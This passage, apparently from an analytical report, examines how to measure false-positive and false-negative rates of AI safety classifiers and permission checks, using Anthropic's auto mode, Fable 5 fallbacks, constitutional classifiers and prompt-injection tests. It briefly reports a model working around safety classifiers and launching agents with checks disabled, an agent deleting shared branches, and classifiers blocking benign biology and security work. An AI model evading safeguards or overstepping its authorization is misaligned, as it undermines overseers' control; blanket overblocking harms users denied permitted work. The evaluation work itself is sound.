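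Events that are very rare per completion can still affect a noticeable share of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with the checks turned off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). If each session had 200 completions, up to 2% of sessions could contain one.

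### Fable 5's average and the biologists

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that check conversations rather than an agent's commands. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor), a less capable Claude model answers. Anthropic calls this a fallback, but we can treat it as a block because the user doesn't get Fable 5's answer.

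At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Users could have very different experiences under that same average. Suppose 1,000 people have 20 sessions each, and the safeguards trigger in 1,000 of the 20,000 sessions. That could mean one session for every user, which would be a minor annoyance, or every session for 50 users and none for the other 950.

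For biology, Fable 5 was closer to the second case. The launch announcement acknowledged that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later described the model as having launched with "almost all biology queries blocked", a deliberate choice to accept many false positives at first. A hypothetical 100,000 sessions show how this fits with the average:

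| | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% |
| Everything else | 97,000 | 1,940 | 2% |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,790 | 4.8% |

Independent tests found a similar contrast. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from two companies that evaluate models. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would see either outcome, because a benchmark's designers choose its mix of questions.

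### Three reductions that sound alike

Anthropic had expected to loosen the safeguards and to see fewer fallbacks on benign requests. At launch, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called the safeguards "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

In August, Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The effect on all fallbacks depends on how many of them concerned biology:

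reduction in all fallbacks = reduction in biology fallbacks × biology's share of all fallbacks

In the hypothetical sessions above, biology accounts for 2,850 of the 4,790 affected sessions. If 85% of those no longer had a fallback, the total would fall by about 51%. In a coding product where only a tenth of fallbacks concerned biology, the same change would lower the total by 8.5%. After the cut, about 14% of the biology sessions in the example would still contain a fallback, several times the overall average.

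The 85% is also an average over different kinds of biology. The update mainly helps people who want to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study for a course. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so a virologist might see almost no change. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeated the figure but described the safeguards as firing 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim than 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. If 900 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks were on such requests and the other 100 stayed the same, an 85% cut in the 900 would reduce the total by 76.5%.

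The September announcement of Fable 5.1 made two claims about cybersecurity: that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session, on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported only the claim about interventions, and applied it to "some users" without mentioning Claude Code.

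Interventions include correct blocks, so false positives and interventions needn't fall by the same percentage. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times in 1,000 sessions, 70 times wrongly and 30 times correctly. If false positives fell by 60% and correct blocks stayed the same, 58 interventions would remain, a reduction of 42%. For interventions to fall by 60% without losing any correct blocks, false positives would have to fall from 70 to 10, or by 86%. Both could fall by 60% only if correct blocks also fell by 60% or if there had been none.

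Anthropic attributes part of the reduction in false positives to its decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. But its System Card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block", and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block this work. Those earlier blocks count as false positives only if we judge the old classifier by the new policy. Allowing these requests reduces interventions, but it doesn't show that the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dangerous ones.

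The average number of interventions per session can fall without reducing the number of affected sessions. If 10 sessions in 100 had ten interventions each and now have four each, the average has fallen by 60%, but the same 10 users still have trouble. They may well be security professionals, since Fable 5.1 still redirects penetration testing and exploit generation to other models.

### Choosing the unit

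The best unit is usually the one in which somebody bears the cost of the error:

| Who bears the cost | What to count | Rate to report |
|---|---|---|
| A developer improving the classifier | Distinct judged actions or requests | FPR and FNR |
| A user whose work stops | Sessions | Share with at least one false block, and share that stopped |
| A person harmed by the agent | Dangerous tasks | Share in which the harm occurred |
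| A customer deciding whether to keep the product | Users over a week or month | Share with repeated false blocks |

The effect of a block can also differ between products. In Anthropic's apps, the switch to another model is automatic, but developers who use the Claude API have to set up fallbacks themselves. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task. A session that ends and one that continues with a slightly weaker model shouldn't count as the same event. Vals AI handled this well by publishing one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

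Whatever the unit, an evaluator should also report separate rates for groups whose work differs in ways likely to trigger the classifier. For Fable 5, these would be everyday medical questions, professional biology, defensive security and everything else, each with its own number of benign requests. Choosing the groups before looking at the results prevents a vendor from merging a badly affected group into a larger one. If the logs don't show what kind of work people do, the evaluator can still report how many users had a false block in more than, say, half of their sessions. That count would include badly affected users even if there were too few of them to change the average.

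## Deciding which blocks were mistakes

The calculations so far assume we know which actions were dangerous. A log shows that a classifier blocked a command, but an evaluator has to decide whether it should have. The evaluator might count an action as dangerous if it would have caused harm, if it broke a written policy, if the user had not authorized it, or if the user would have objected. These standards often give different results, and every denominator in this report depends on which one the evaluator chooses.

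### One command under four standards

In the earlier example, an agent deletes branches on a shared server after a user says "clean up old branches". Suppose the company has a written rule that agents may never delete branches on that server. The labels below cover three versions of this example. A branch is "merged" if its changes are already in the main code, so deleting it loses no work.

| Standard | Vague request; user meant these branches; all merged | User named these exact branches; one held a colleague's unmerged work | Vague request; user meant only local branches; all merged |
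|---|---|---|---|
| Would cause harm | Benign | Dangerous | Benign |
| Breaks written policy | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Not authorized by the user | Dangerous | Benign | Dangerous |
| User would object, knowing the facts | Benign | Dangerous | Dangerous |

The agent issues the same command each time, but no two standards give the same labels in all three versions. Anthropic mainly applies the authorization standard here. It instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

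People ultimately want to prevent harm, but harm is hard to observe because a blocked action never runs. Wu and colleagues solve this by running each command in a sandbox that they can roll back. One of their examples is a command that deletes old build files and recompiles a project. In one workspace it deletes only those files, but in another the project's build script makes it delete the source code too. A classifier given only the command can't distinguish the two cases, so it will block both about equally often, and its FPR will be close to its recall. One guardrail model they tested, TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 8.8% of their safe twins. Wu and colleagues' own approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without a report of the command's effects, and 1.0% with one. Blocking may have been a reasonable response to the uncertainty,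 but under the harm standard every block of a safe twin is a mistake.

A written policy is easier to apply consistently, but a classifier could enforce a bad policy perfectly and appear to make no errors. Auto mode now has a category of "hard denies", which Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve. These include sending code or secrets to an outside service. If a developer asks the agent to send their own harmless code to such a service, blocking it is correct under the policy but a mistake under the other three standards.

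The authorization standard suits agents well because the classifier can usually judge authorization from the session. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) tests classifiers against this standard in 50 scenarios. Each scenario keeps one operation fixed, such as a refund, and changes only the evidence of permission, so that the operation is allowed in two contexts and forbidden in two. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens for harmful content, allowed all 80 authorized requests in the test set and 72 of the 80 unauthorized ones, for an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 90%. But an unauthorized refund isn't harmful content, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the model does its intended job.

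Asking whether the user would object to the action comes closest to the user's own view, but the answer may depend on hindsight. A user whose branches happened to be merged already may forgive a deletion that was reckless at the time. This standard also leaves out a colleague's lost work if the user doesn't care about it.

An evaluator can score blocks against more than one standard and then calculate error rates under each without relabelling. Anthropic, for example, scored flagged sessions for harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

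### Blocks inside the safety margin

Some blocks of harmless requests are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses a "safety margin", setting its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one is less likely to. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

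Judged by harm, a block inside the margin is usually a false block. Judged by what the classifier is meant to block, it may not be, and Anthropic's definitions don't fully settle the matter:

- A later post on the cybersecurity safeguards defines false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked". It also describes a category of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, of which Anthropic expects to allow many but still blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
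- The August post on biology describes false positives as cases where classifiers "fire on out-of-scope content". Anthropic also uses the term for blocks inside the margin, and for the biology requests that it blocked on purpose at launch.
- The Fable 5.1 system card, as mentioned above, counts only uses that the classifier is "not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, even though it acknowledges that some people have innocuous reasons for them. Blocking those people is a mistake by the harm standard but not by this definition. The card doesn't make clear whether a block inside the margin counts as intended.

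Suppose a classifier rules on 10,000 requests, with these hypothetical results:

| Kind of request | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless, but of a kind the policy blocks | 100 | 95 |
| Probably benign, inside the margin | 300 | 240 |
| Clearly benign | 9,500 | 20 |

The classifier makes 450 blocks in total. The rates depend on which of them count as false:

| What counts as a false block | False blocks | FPR | FDP | FNR |
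|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any block of a harmless request | 355 | 3.6% | 79% | 5% |
| Any block outside the policy, including the margin | 260 | 2.7% | 58% | 5% |
| Only blocks outside both the policy and the margin | 20 | 0.2% | 4% | 14% |

Changing the definition cuts the FPR by a factor of 17 and reduces the share of blocks counted as mistakes from more than half to almost none. But the narrowest definition also raises the FNR from 5% to 14%, because if the classifier is supposed to block everything inside the margin, the 60 margin requests it allowed are misses. A company that took its FPR from the last row and its FNR from the first would be using two incompatible standards.

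A planned false block is as inconvenient for a user as an accidental one, so a rate meant to describe users' experience should count both. Developers also need to know how many blocks were planned. In this example, correcting every accidental error would remove only 20 of the 355 blocks of harmless requests, and reducing the other 335 would require a narrower policy or a smaller margin.

### What a user's approval shows

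Users approve and reject commands as they work, so their decisions provide labels with little extra work, and OpenAI used them to test Auto-review. The 0.9% of requests that the reviewer denied were false blocks only if the users had been right to approve them. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack expertise or are tired of reviewing.

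Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command, gives a more direct measure of what an approval is worth. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew that they were being evaluated but not on what, and nothing dangerous ran, whatever they chose. The full table compares their decisions with auto mode's verdicts:

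| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers approved 86.4% of the commands, and auto mode allowed 11%. The commands were dangerous, so none of auto mode's blocks were mistakes. But if an evaluator didn't know this and used the testers' decisions as labels, auto mode would appear to have blocked 800 of 910 benign commands, for an FPR of 88%, and 85% of its blocks would appear to be mistakes.

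The study has several weaknesses as a guide to real users. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would, although they may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. A substituted command may have had little to do with the task, which could make it easier for a classifier to recognize as unauthorized. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would approve 59% of them.

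Approval seems to be very weak evidence that an action was benign. If people approve 86.4% of dangerous commands and 97% of benign ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864 / 0.97, or 0.89. In the running example, this would lower the chance of danger only from 0.10% to 0.09%. A rejection would multiply the odds by 13.6 / 3, or about 4.5, but the chance of danger would still be below 0.5%. These figures are rough because the two approval rates come from different groups of people.

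The same problem may affect the 52 real dangerous actions used to measure auto mode's 17% false negative rate, since Anthropic found them partly through employees' denials. If employees overlook most dangerous actions, the set probably contains too many conspicuous ones, which may also be easier for a classifier to catch.

### Overrides, appeals, experts and models

A user's override of a block shows that they wanted the action to run. The block may still have been correct under the authorization standard, because the user may not have given clear permission until then. Users also never override many false blocks, because the agent finds another way to do the task.

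Appeals can also leave mistakes uncounted. The videos that TikTok reinstated, for example, are only the mistakes that its reviews found. Overrides and appeals both concern blocked actions, so they can help estimate the FDP but give no information about misses.

Experts are slower and more expensive, and they also disagree. Three annotators with security experience independently labelled the 200 contexts in the test by Jing and colleagues, using a shared guideline. They all agreed on 186. After discussing the other 14, they changed the majority's label on three. This is good agreement, but each scenario came with a written policy and all the relevant evidence, which real sessions often lack. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement among experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in studies of satellite images.

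Using a second model as a judge lets researchers label far more actions. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from older models and used a language model to label which sessions were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. The comparison is useful because both classifiers are scored against the same labels, but the reliability of the block rates depends on how well the language model judged which sessions were purely defensive.

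Labels for actions also can't show why a block happened. In one configuration that Jing and colleagues tested, a small model denied only 22 of 80 unauthorized requests. The other 58 failed because the software couldn't read the model's answer, but counting them as blocks gives perfect recall. With a different output format, the model completed 71 of the 80 authorized requests instead of 10 and still stopped every unauthorized one.

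### How label errors change the rates

A small share of wrong labels can ruin a measured FNR when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that in the running example, a labeller correctly identifies all 100 dangerous actions but wrongly labels 0.5% of the 100,000 benign ones as dangerous. If these errors have nothing to do with the classifier's verdicts, the classifier blocks 0.4% of the 500 mislabelled actions, or 2, and allows the other 498:

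| | Correct labels | With 500 false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | 100 | 600 |
| Labelled dangerous and allowed | 17 | 515 |
| Labelled benign | 100,000 | 99,500 |
| Labelled benign and blocked | 400 | 398 |
| FNR | 17% | 85.8% |
| FPR | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| FDP | 82.8% | 82.4% |

The classifier seems to miss 86% of dangerous actions because five-sixths of the actions labelled dangerous are harmless. The FPR hardly changes, because its denominator falls only from 100,000 to 99,500. To keep the measured FNR at or below 20%, the labeller could mislabel at most three of the 100,000 benign actions.

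Errors in the other direction change the error rates much less. If the labeller instead marked 10 of the 100 dangerous actions as benign, again regardless of the verdicts, the FNR would stay at about 17% and the FPR would rise only to 0.41%. Such errors matter more when the sample is small. If 10 of the 10,000 real calls in Anthropic's test of auto mode were dangerous but counted as benign, about 8 of the roughly 40 blocks were correct, and the true FPR was 0.32% instead of 0.4%.

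If we know the labeller's own error rates, we can correct the counts. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived formulas for medical tests that researchers have checked against an imperfect reference. His formula for the true number of positive cases can be rewritten as:

true dangerous actions = (actions labelled dangerous − labeller's FPR × all actions) / (labeller's recall − labeller's FPR)

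Here it gives (600 − 0.005 × 100,100) / (1 − 0.005), or 100, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the labeller's FPR. If we thought the FPR was 0.55% instead of 0.5%, we would estimate 50 dangerous actions. At 0.6%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. Nobody is likely to know a labeller's error rate that precisely.

It is more practical to have a careful reviewer recheck all 600 actions labelled dangerous, both the 85 that the classifier blocked and the 515 that it apparently missed. Rechecking only the apparent misses would correct the labelling errors that count against the classifier but leave those that count in its favour.

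### Judges that share the classifier's mistakes

The judge's errors above were independent of the classifier's. But a judge built on a similar model, or given similar instructions, may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined happened because the classifier misread the user's consent, and a judge that misread it the same way would label those actions benign.

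Suppose a judge repeats half of the classifier's errors and is otherwise right. It labels 200 of the 400 false blocks dangerous and about half of the 17 misses benign. The measured FPR falls from 0.4% to 0.2%, the FDP from 83% to 41%, and the FNR from 17% to about 3%. If the judge repeated every error, all three measured rates would be zero.

Foody found the same pattern in simulations. Labelling errors that are independent of the classifier's errors usually make it look less accurate than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look more accurate. In one simulation, 30% of the reference labels were wrong in the same way as the classifier's labels, and a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high on a widely recommended measure of accuracy.

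High overall agreement between a judge and a human doesn't rule this out. In the last example, the judge mislabels about 200 of 100,100 actions, so a human would agree with it 99.8% of the time, yet it mislabels about 41% of the blocks. A human check should report agreement separately for blocked and allowed actions.

It also helps if the judge has evidence that the classifier lacked, such as a record of what the command did, though a judge can still misread that evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that helps score one of their benchmarks can err in the same way as their approver.

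### Unclear cases

Some actions have no clearly correct label, even after careful review. In the test by Jing and colleagues, the labels for two of the 200 contexts depended on how strictly one read a rule about who could issue an approval. They kept the experts' labels for the main results and also reported results without those two cases. Wu and colleagues revised one benchmark's scoring to remove what they considered false positives, but also reported results under the original scoring. Their system had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes under both, so readers don't need to agree with the revision to accept the ranking.

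An evaluator can do the same for individual actions by calculating the rates with every unclear case labelled benign and again with every one labelled dangerous. Suppose that in the running example, 40 of the 400 false blocks are unclear, as are 10 of the actions that were allowed and labelled benign:

| How unclear cases are labelled | FPR | FDP | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benign | 0.40% | 83% | 17% |
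| All dangerous | 0.36% | 75% | 18% |
| Always in the classifier's favour | 0.36% | 75% | 12% |
| Always against the classifier | 0.40% | 83% | 25% |

The first two rows make the FNR look almost certain, because labelling every unclear case dangerous adds correct blocks as well as misses. The last two rows show its full range. Labelling in the classifier's favour counts the 40 blocked cases as dangerous and the 10 allowed ones as benign, so the FNR is 17 / 140. Labelling against the classifier swaps those labels, so the FNR is 27 / 110.

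## Estimating the rates from logs and small samples

A production log records the classifier's verdicts but not the correct labels. In the running example, the log contains 483 blocks and 99,617 allowed actions. A team could check every block by hand in a few days, but there are too many allowed actions to check this way, and the 17 misses are among them.

### Labelling the blocks

Labelling all 483 blocks would show that 400 were false, for an FDP of 82.8%. It would also give a close estimate of the FPR, even though nobody has counted the benign actions. If the team treats every allowed action as benign, the estimate is 400 / (400 + 99,617), or 0.39993%, compared with the true 0.4%. Even if 1% of the allowed actions were dangerous, the FPR would be 0.404%.

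A random sample of the blocks is often enough. Suppose the team labels 100 of them and finds that 83 are false. The 95% confidence interval for the FDP is then 74% to 89%, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of such samples. Multiplying both ends by the block rate of 0.48% gives an FPR between 0.36% and 0.43%.

The team has to choose those blocks at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the equivalent problem in medicine. The share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if doctors use only the test result to decide whom to examine further, but it may become biased if they also consider other information about the patient. A team that labelled only the blocks users complained about would probably overestimate the FDP, since users have less reason to complain about a correct block.

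### Why a random sample of allowed actions finds so little

Suppose the team also labels 1,000 random allowed actions. There is an 84% chance that it finds no misses, which would suggest an FNR of 0%. To see how many misses there could still be, let r be the share of allowed actions that are dangerous. The chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the rule of three:

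95% upper bound after no errors in n cases ≈ 3 / n

For 1,000 actions the bound is 0.3%, or about 299 misses among the 99,617 allowed actions. With 83 correct blocks, 299 misses would mean an FNR of 299 / 382, or 78%. The FNR could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 78%.

Finding a miss would not help much, because one miss in 1,000 scales up to about 100 in the whole log, for an estimated FNR of 55%. The estimate is therefore either 0% or at least 55%, never near the true 17%. To find ten misses on average, the team would have to label nearly 59,000 allowed actions.

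Medical researchers call this problem partial verification, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary cancer scan of 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. If these cancer rates hold for everyone in each group, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer. The corrected recall is 67 / 117, or 57%.

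The same mistake is easy to make with a guardrail classifier. If the team calculated the rates from its 1,483 labelled actions without scaling up the counts, recall would be 100% and the FPR would be 400 / 1,400, or 29%.

The correction assumes that, among actions with the same verdict, the chance of being checked doesn't depend on whether the action was dangerous. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) calls this the missing-at-random assumption. Random sampling satisfies it, but incident reports don't, because people usually report an action after it has done damage. Incident reports can show the minimum number of misses, but not the total.

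Even when the assumption holds, the corrected recall is unreliable if the sample contains few misses. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because its sample contained no misses. They calculated that a single miss would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study with 32 misses reported 65%, and 25 or 40 misses would have changed that only to 68% or 62%. A team should plan its sample around the number of misses it expects to find. The log in the running example contains only 17 misses, so the team would need to combine several such logs to find 30.

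### Sampling where misses are more likely

If the classifier produces a score, the team can label a larger share of the allowed actions that came close to being blocked. It then has to weight each action by the inverse of its chance of being selected:

estimated misses = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over all misses found

Suppose 1,000 of the allowed actions have high scores and include 15 of the 17 misses. The team spends 400 of its 1,000 labels on them and the other 600 on the rest:

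| Score | Allowed actions | True misses | Labelled | Weight | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 15 | 400 | 2.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Low | 98,617 | 2 | 600 | 164 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 99,617 | 17 | 1,000 | | 6 | 15 |

The same number of labels as before now gives an estimated FNR of 15 / 98, or 15%. The 95% interval for the high-scoring group is about 7 to 32 misses. If the low-scoring group contained no misses, the FNR would be between 8% and 28%.

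However, the team can't be sure that the low-scoring group contains no misses. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the group could be dangerous, which would mean 493 misses and an FNR of 86%. If the team had found even one miss among the 600, the estimate would have risen by 164 misses. The weighted sample gives a much better estimate than a random one, but it can't rule out a high FNR unless the team has other evidence that low-scoring actions are nearly always safe. That is hardest to show for unfamiliar attacks, because a classifier that doesn't recognize an attack will give it a low score.

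Every allowed action needs some chance of being selected, or misses of certain kinds could never enter the estimate. As long as this holds, a poor score doesn't bias the estimated number of misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which recommends a similar method for estimating how much prohibited content a platform misses, explains that a bad score only makes the sampling less efficient. The scores are still best used to sort actions into groups, not as probabilities of danger, because neural networks' scores are often badly calibrated, especially for rare categories (*Low-Shot Validation*, 2021).

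In practice, sampling across the score range can estimate recall much more precisely than random sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on a classifier that looks for paragraphs about wages in notes of conversations with firms, drawing 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range, weighting them, and repeating this 1,000 times. The recall estimates averaged 0.951, compared with a true value of 0.950. Their reported variance was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

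Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, go further by favouring high-risk cases within each group. On images of handwritten digits, with 100 labels, this reduced the mean squared error to about a ninth of that from random sampling. But on a second set of digits, sampling by score without groups worked better. On breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, though combining it with groups did better.

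Marsigli and Lopez de Haro estimate the overall error rate, which would be a poor target in the running example because 400 of the 417 errors are false blocks. If the team applies their method only to allowed actions, it estimates the false omission rate, from which the team can calculate the number of misses.

Some classifiers don't report a score, but a two-pass design like auto mode's provides a rough substitute. At the published error rates, the second pass would release about 8,110 actions that the first pass had flagged, including about 10 of the 17 misses. Misses would be about 18 times as common among these released actions as among actions that the first pass allowed. Still, only about one released action in 800 would be a miss, so the team would need thousands of labels.

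### The block rate as an upper bound on the FPR

A team that hasn't labelled anything can still put a limit on the FPR. The block rate combines false and correct blocks. With p as the base rate:

block rate = (1 − p) × FPR + p × recall

The second term can't be negative, so:

FPR ≤ block rate / (1 − p)

When dangerous actions are rare, dividing by 1 − p makes almost no difference, so the block rate is close to the upper bound. In the running example, the bound is 0.48%, which is close to the true FPR of 0.4% because most of the blocks are false. In the earlier example of a surge to 10,000 dangerous actions, most blocks are correct, so the bound would rise to 8.7% while the FPR stayed at 0.4%.

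Evaluators often treat ordinary traffic as if it were all benign and call the block rate a false positive rate (FPR). This overstates the FPR, so it is a cautious choice for a company reporting on its own product. The block rate doesn't measure misses, though, and the FPR could be higher on kinds of benign work that the traffic didn't include.

### Refusal rates of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

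Anthropic used ordinary traffic in this way to test its constitutional classifiers, which check conversations with Claude for help with making weapons. It trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for everyday use. A later version covering chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations by 0.38 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.24 to 0.59), or about 19 additional refusals.

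In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the next generation in a month-long "shadow deployment", running the classifier on real traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. If some of the flagged queries were harmful, the true FPR was probably lower than 0.05%.

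Anthropic also describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The upper-bound argument doesn't support this comparison, because the share of correct blocks may have differed between the two tests. The 0.38% was also a share of conversations, while the 0.05% was a share of queries. The two systems protected different models and covered different weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues' own table has a better comparison, a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their implementation of the earlier design. Measured against that rate, the drop was about 32%. Two intermediate designs had rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, so the final system refused a larger share of queries than either. Its main advantage over them was that it cost much less to run.

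### Intervals for published counts

Rates based on few cases need an interval, and the usual "plus or minus" formula works badly when errors are rare. With no errors, it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval works better. For x errors in n cases, let q = x / n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = (q + z² / 2n ± z × √(q(1 − q) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

If the 17% FNR that Anthropic reported for auto mode means 9 misses in 52 dangerous actions, the interval is about 9% to 30%, so in the running example the classifier might miss anywhere from 9 to 30 of the 100 dangerous actions. The first pass's 6.6% falls between the rates for 3 misses in 52 (an interval of about 2% to 16%) and 4 misses in 52 (about 3% to 18%).

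The second pass adds misses on this set, even though these intervals overlap with the one for the full classifier. The miss rates for the first pass and the full classifier come from the same 52 actions, and the second pass can only release actions that the first pass caught. However, 52 cases are too few to show how common the additional misses would be elsewhere.

The FPR estimate is much more precise. With 40 false blocks in 10,000 benign calls, the FPR is 0.4%, with an interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. At the running example's base rate and recall, that interval corresponds to an FDP between 78% and 87%. The sample of benign calls is so large that uncertainty about the base rate matters far more than sampling error in the FPR. Intervals cover only sampling error, so neither result accounts for wrong labels or for a test set that doesn't resemble the user's own work.

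An error rate with a large denominator can still rest on a small count. Outside testers made about 198,000 attempts to break Cunningham and colleagues' final system and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems compared. But a 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, or from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. The other three systems had rates between 0.009 and 0.019, all within that interval. The final system may well be the most robust, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence for ranking it above the others.

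### When a test finds no errors

A small test can show zero errors even when the true error rate is above zero. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's actions with fixed rules, a classifier and a language model. With its default settings, the system blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 benign actions. The paper reports "zero false positives", but by the rule of three the true FPR could be as high as 6%. The Wilson interval's upper limit is 7%, because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

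In the running example, an FPR of 6% would produce 6,000 false blocks. To show that the FPR is below auto mode's 0.4%, an evaluator would need about 750 benign actions without a false block.

The system's maximum-security setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 benign actions, an FPR of 36% with an interval of 24% to 50%. Fokou attributes four of those 18 false blocks to random variation in the language model, which handles those commands the same way under both settings. A second run with the default settings might therefore have blocked some of them. Running each benign action several times would have shown how often random variation causes a false block.

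Fokou also improved the rules after testing revealed gaps, then reported results for the improved version. A system tuned to a particular set of attacks will usually do better on them than on new ones, and the interval for the system's miss rate, 0.4% to 3.1%, doesn't account for this. Measuring the effect would require a new set of attacks.

*CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test of how coding agents respond to prompt injection, has an even smaller set of benign cases. Its April 2026 evaluation reports no false positives across all models and runs, but it included only 10 benign samples. For a single run with no false positives on 10 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 26%. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for such small samples.) Testing more models on the same 10 samples doesn't show how any of them would handle other kinds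 of harmless work.

### Repeated trials and clustered errors

The formulas above assume that the cases are independent. In the prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts against each Claude model with auto mode succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the test consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results.

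The repeated runs help estimate how often these particular scenarios would succeed. For estimating how many new scenarios of the same kind would succeed, however, the sample size is only 72, and the upper bound is about 4%. Neither estimate covers attacks designed to get past auto mode, because the attackers had optimized theirs against an older Claude model.

Zero successes would be unsurprising even without a classifier. At the 0.09% success rate already mentioned for Claude models with no permission checks, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time.

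False blocks in an agent's log cluster similarly. If the 40 false blocks in Anthropic's 10,000 calls came in runs averaging two, as in the earlier example, the interval for the FPR would widen from 0.29%–0.54% to roughly 0.2%–0.6%. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the calls came from, so readers can't tell how much wider the interval should be.

An evaluator with the full log can allow for clustering by resampling whole sessions, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

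1. Draw sessions at random from the log, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original log.
2. Keep every action in each session drawn, along with its label and sampling weight, and include a session twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Recalculate the rate from these actions.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

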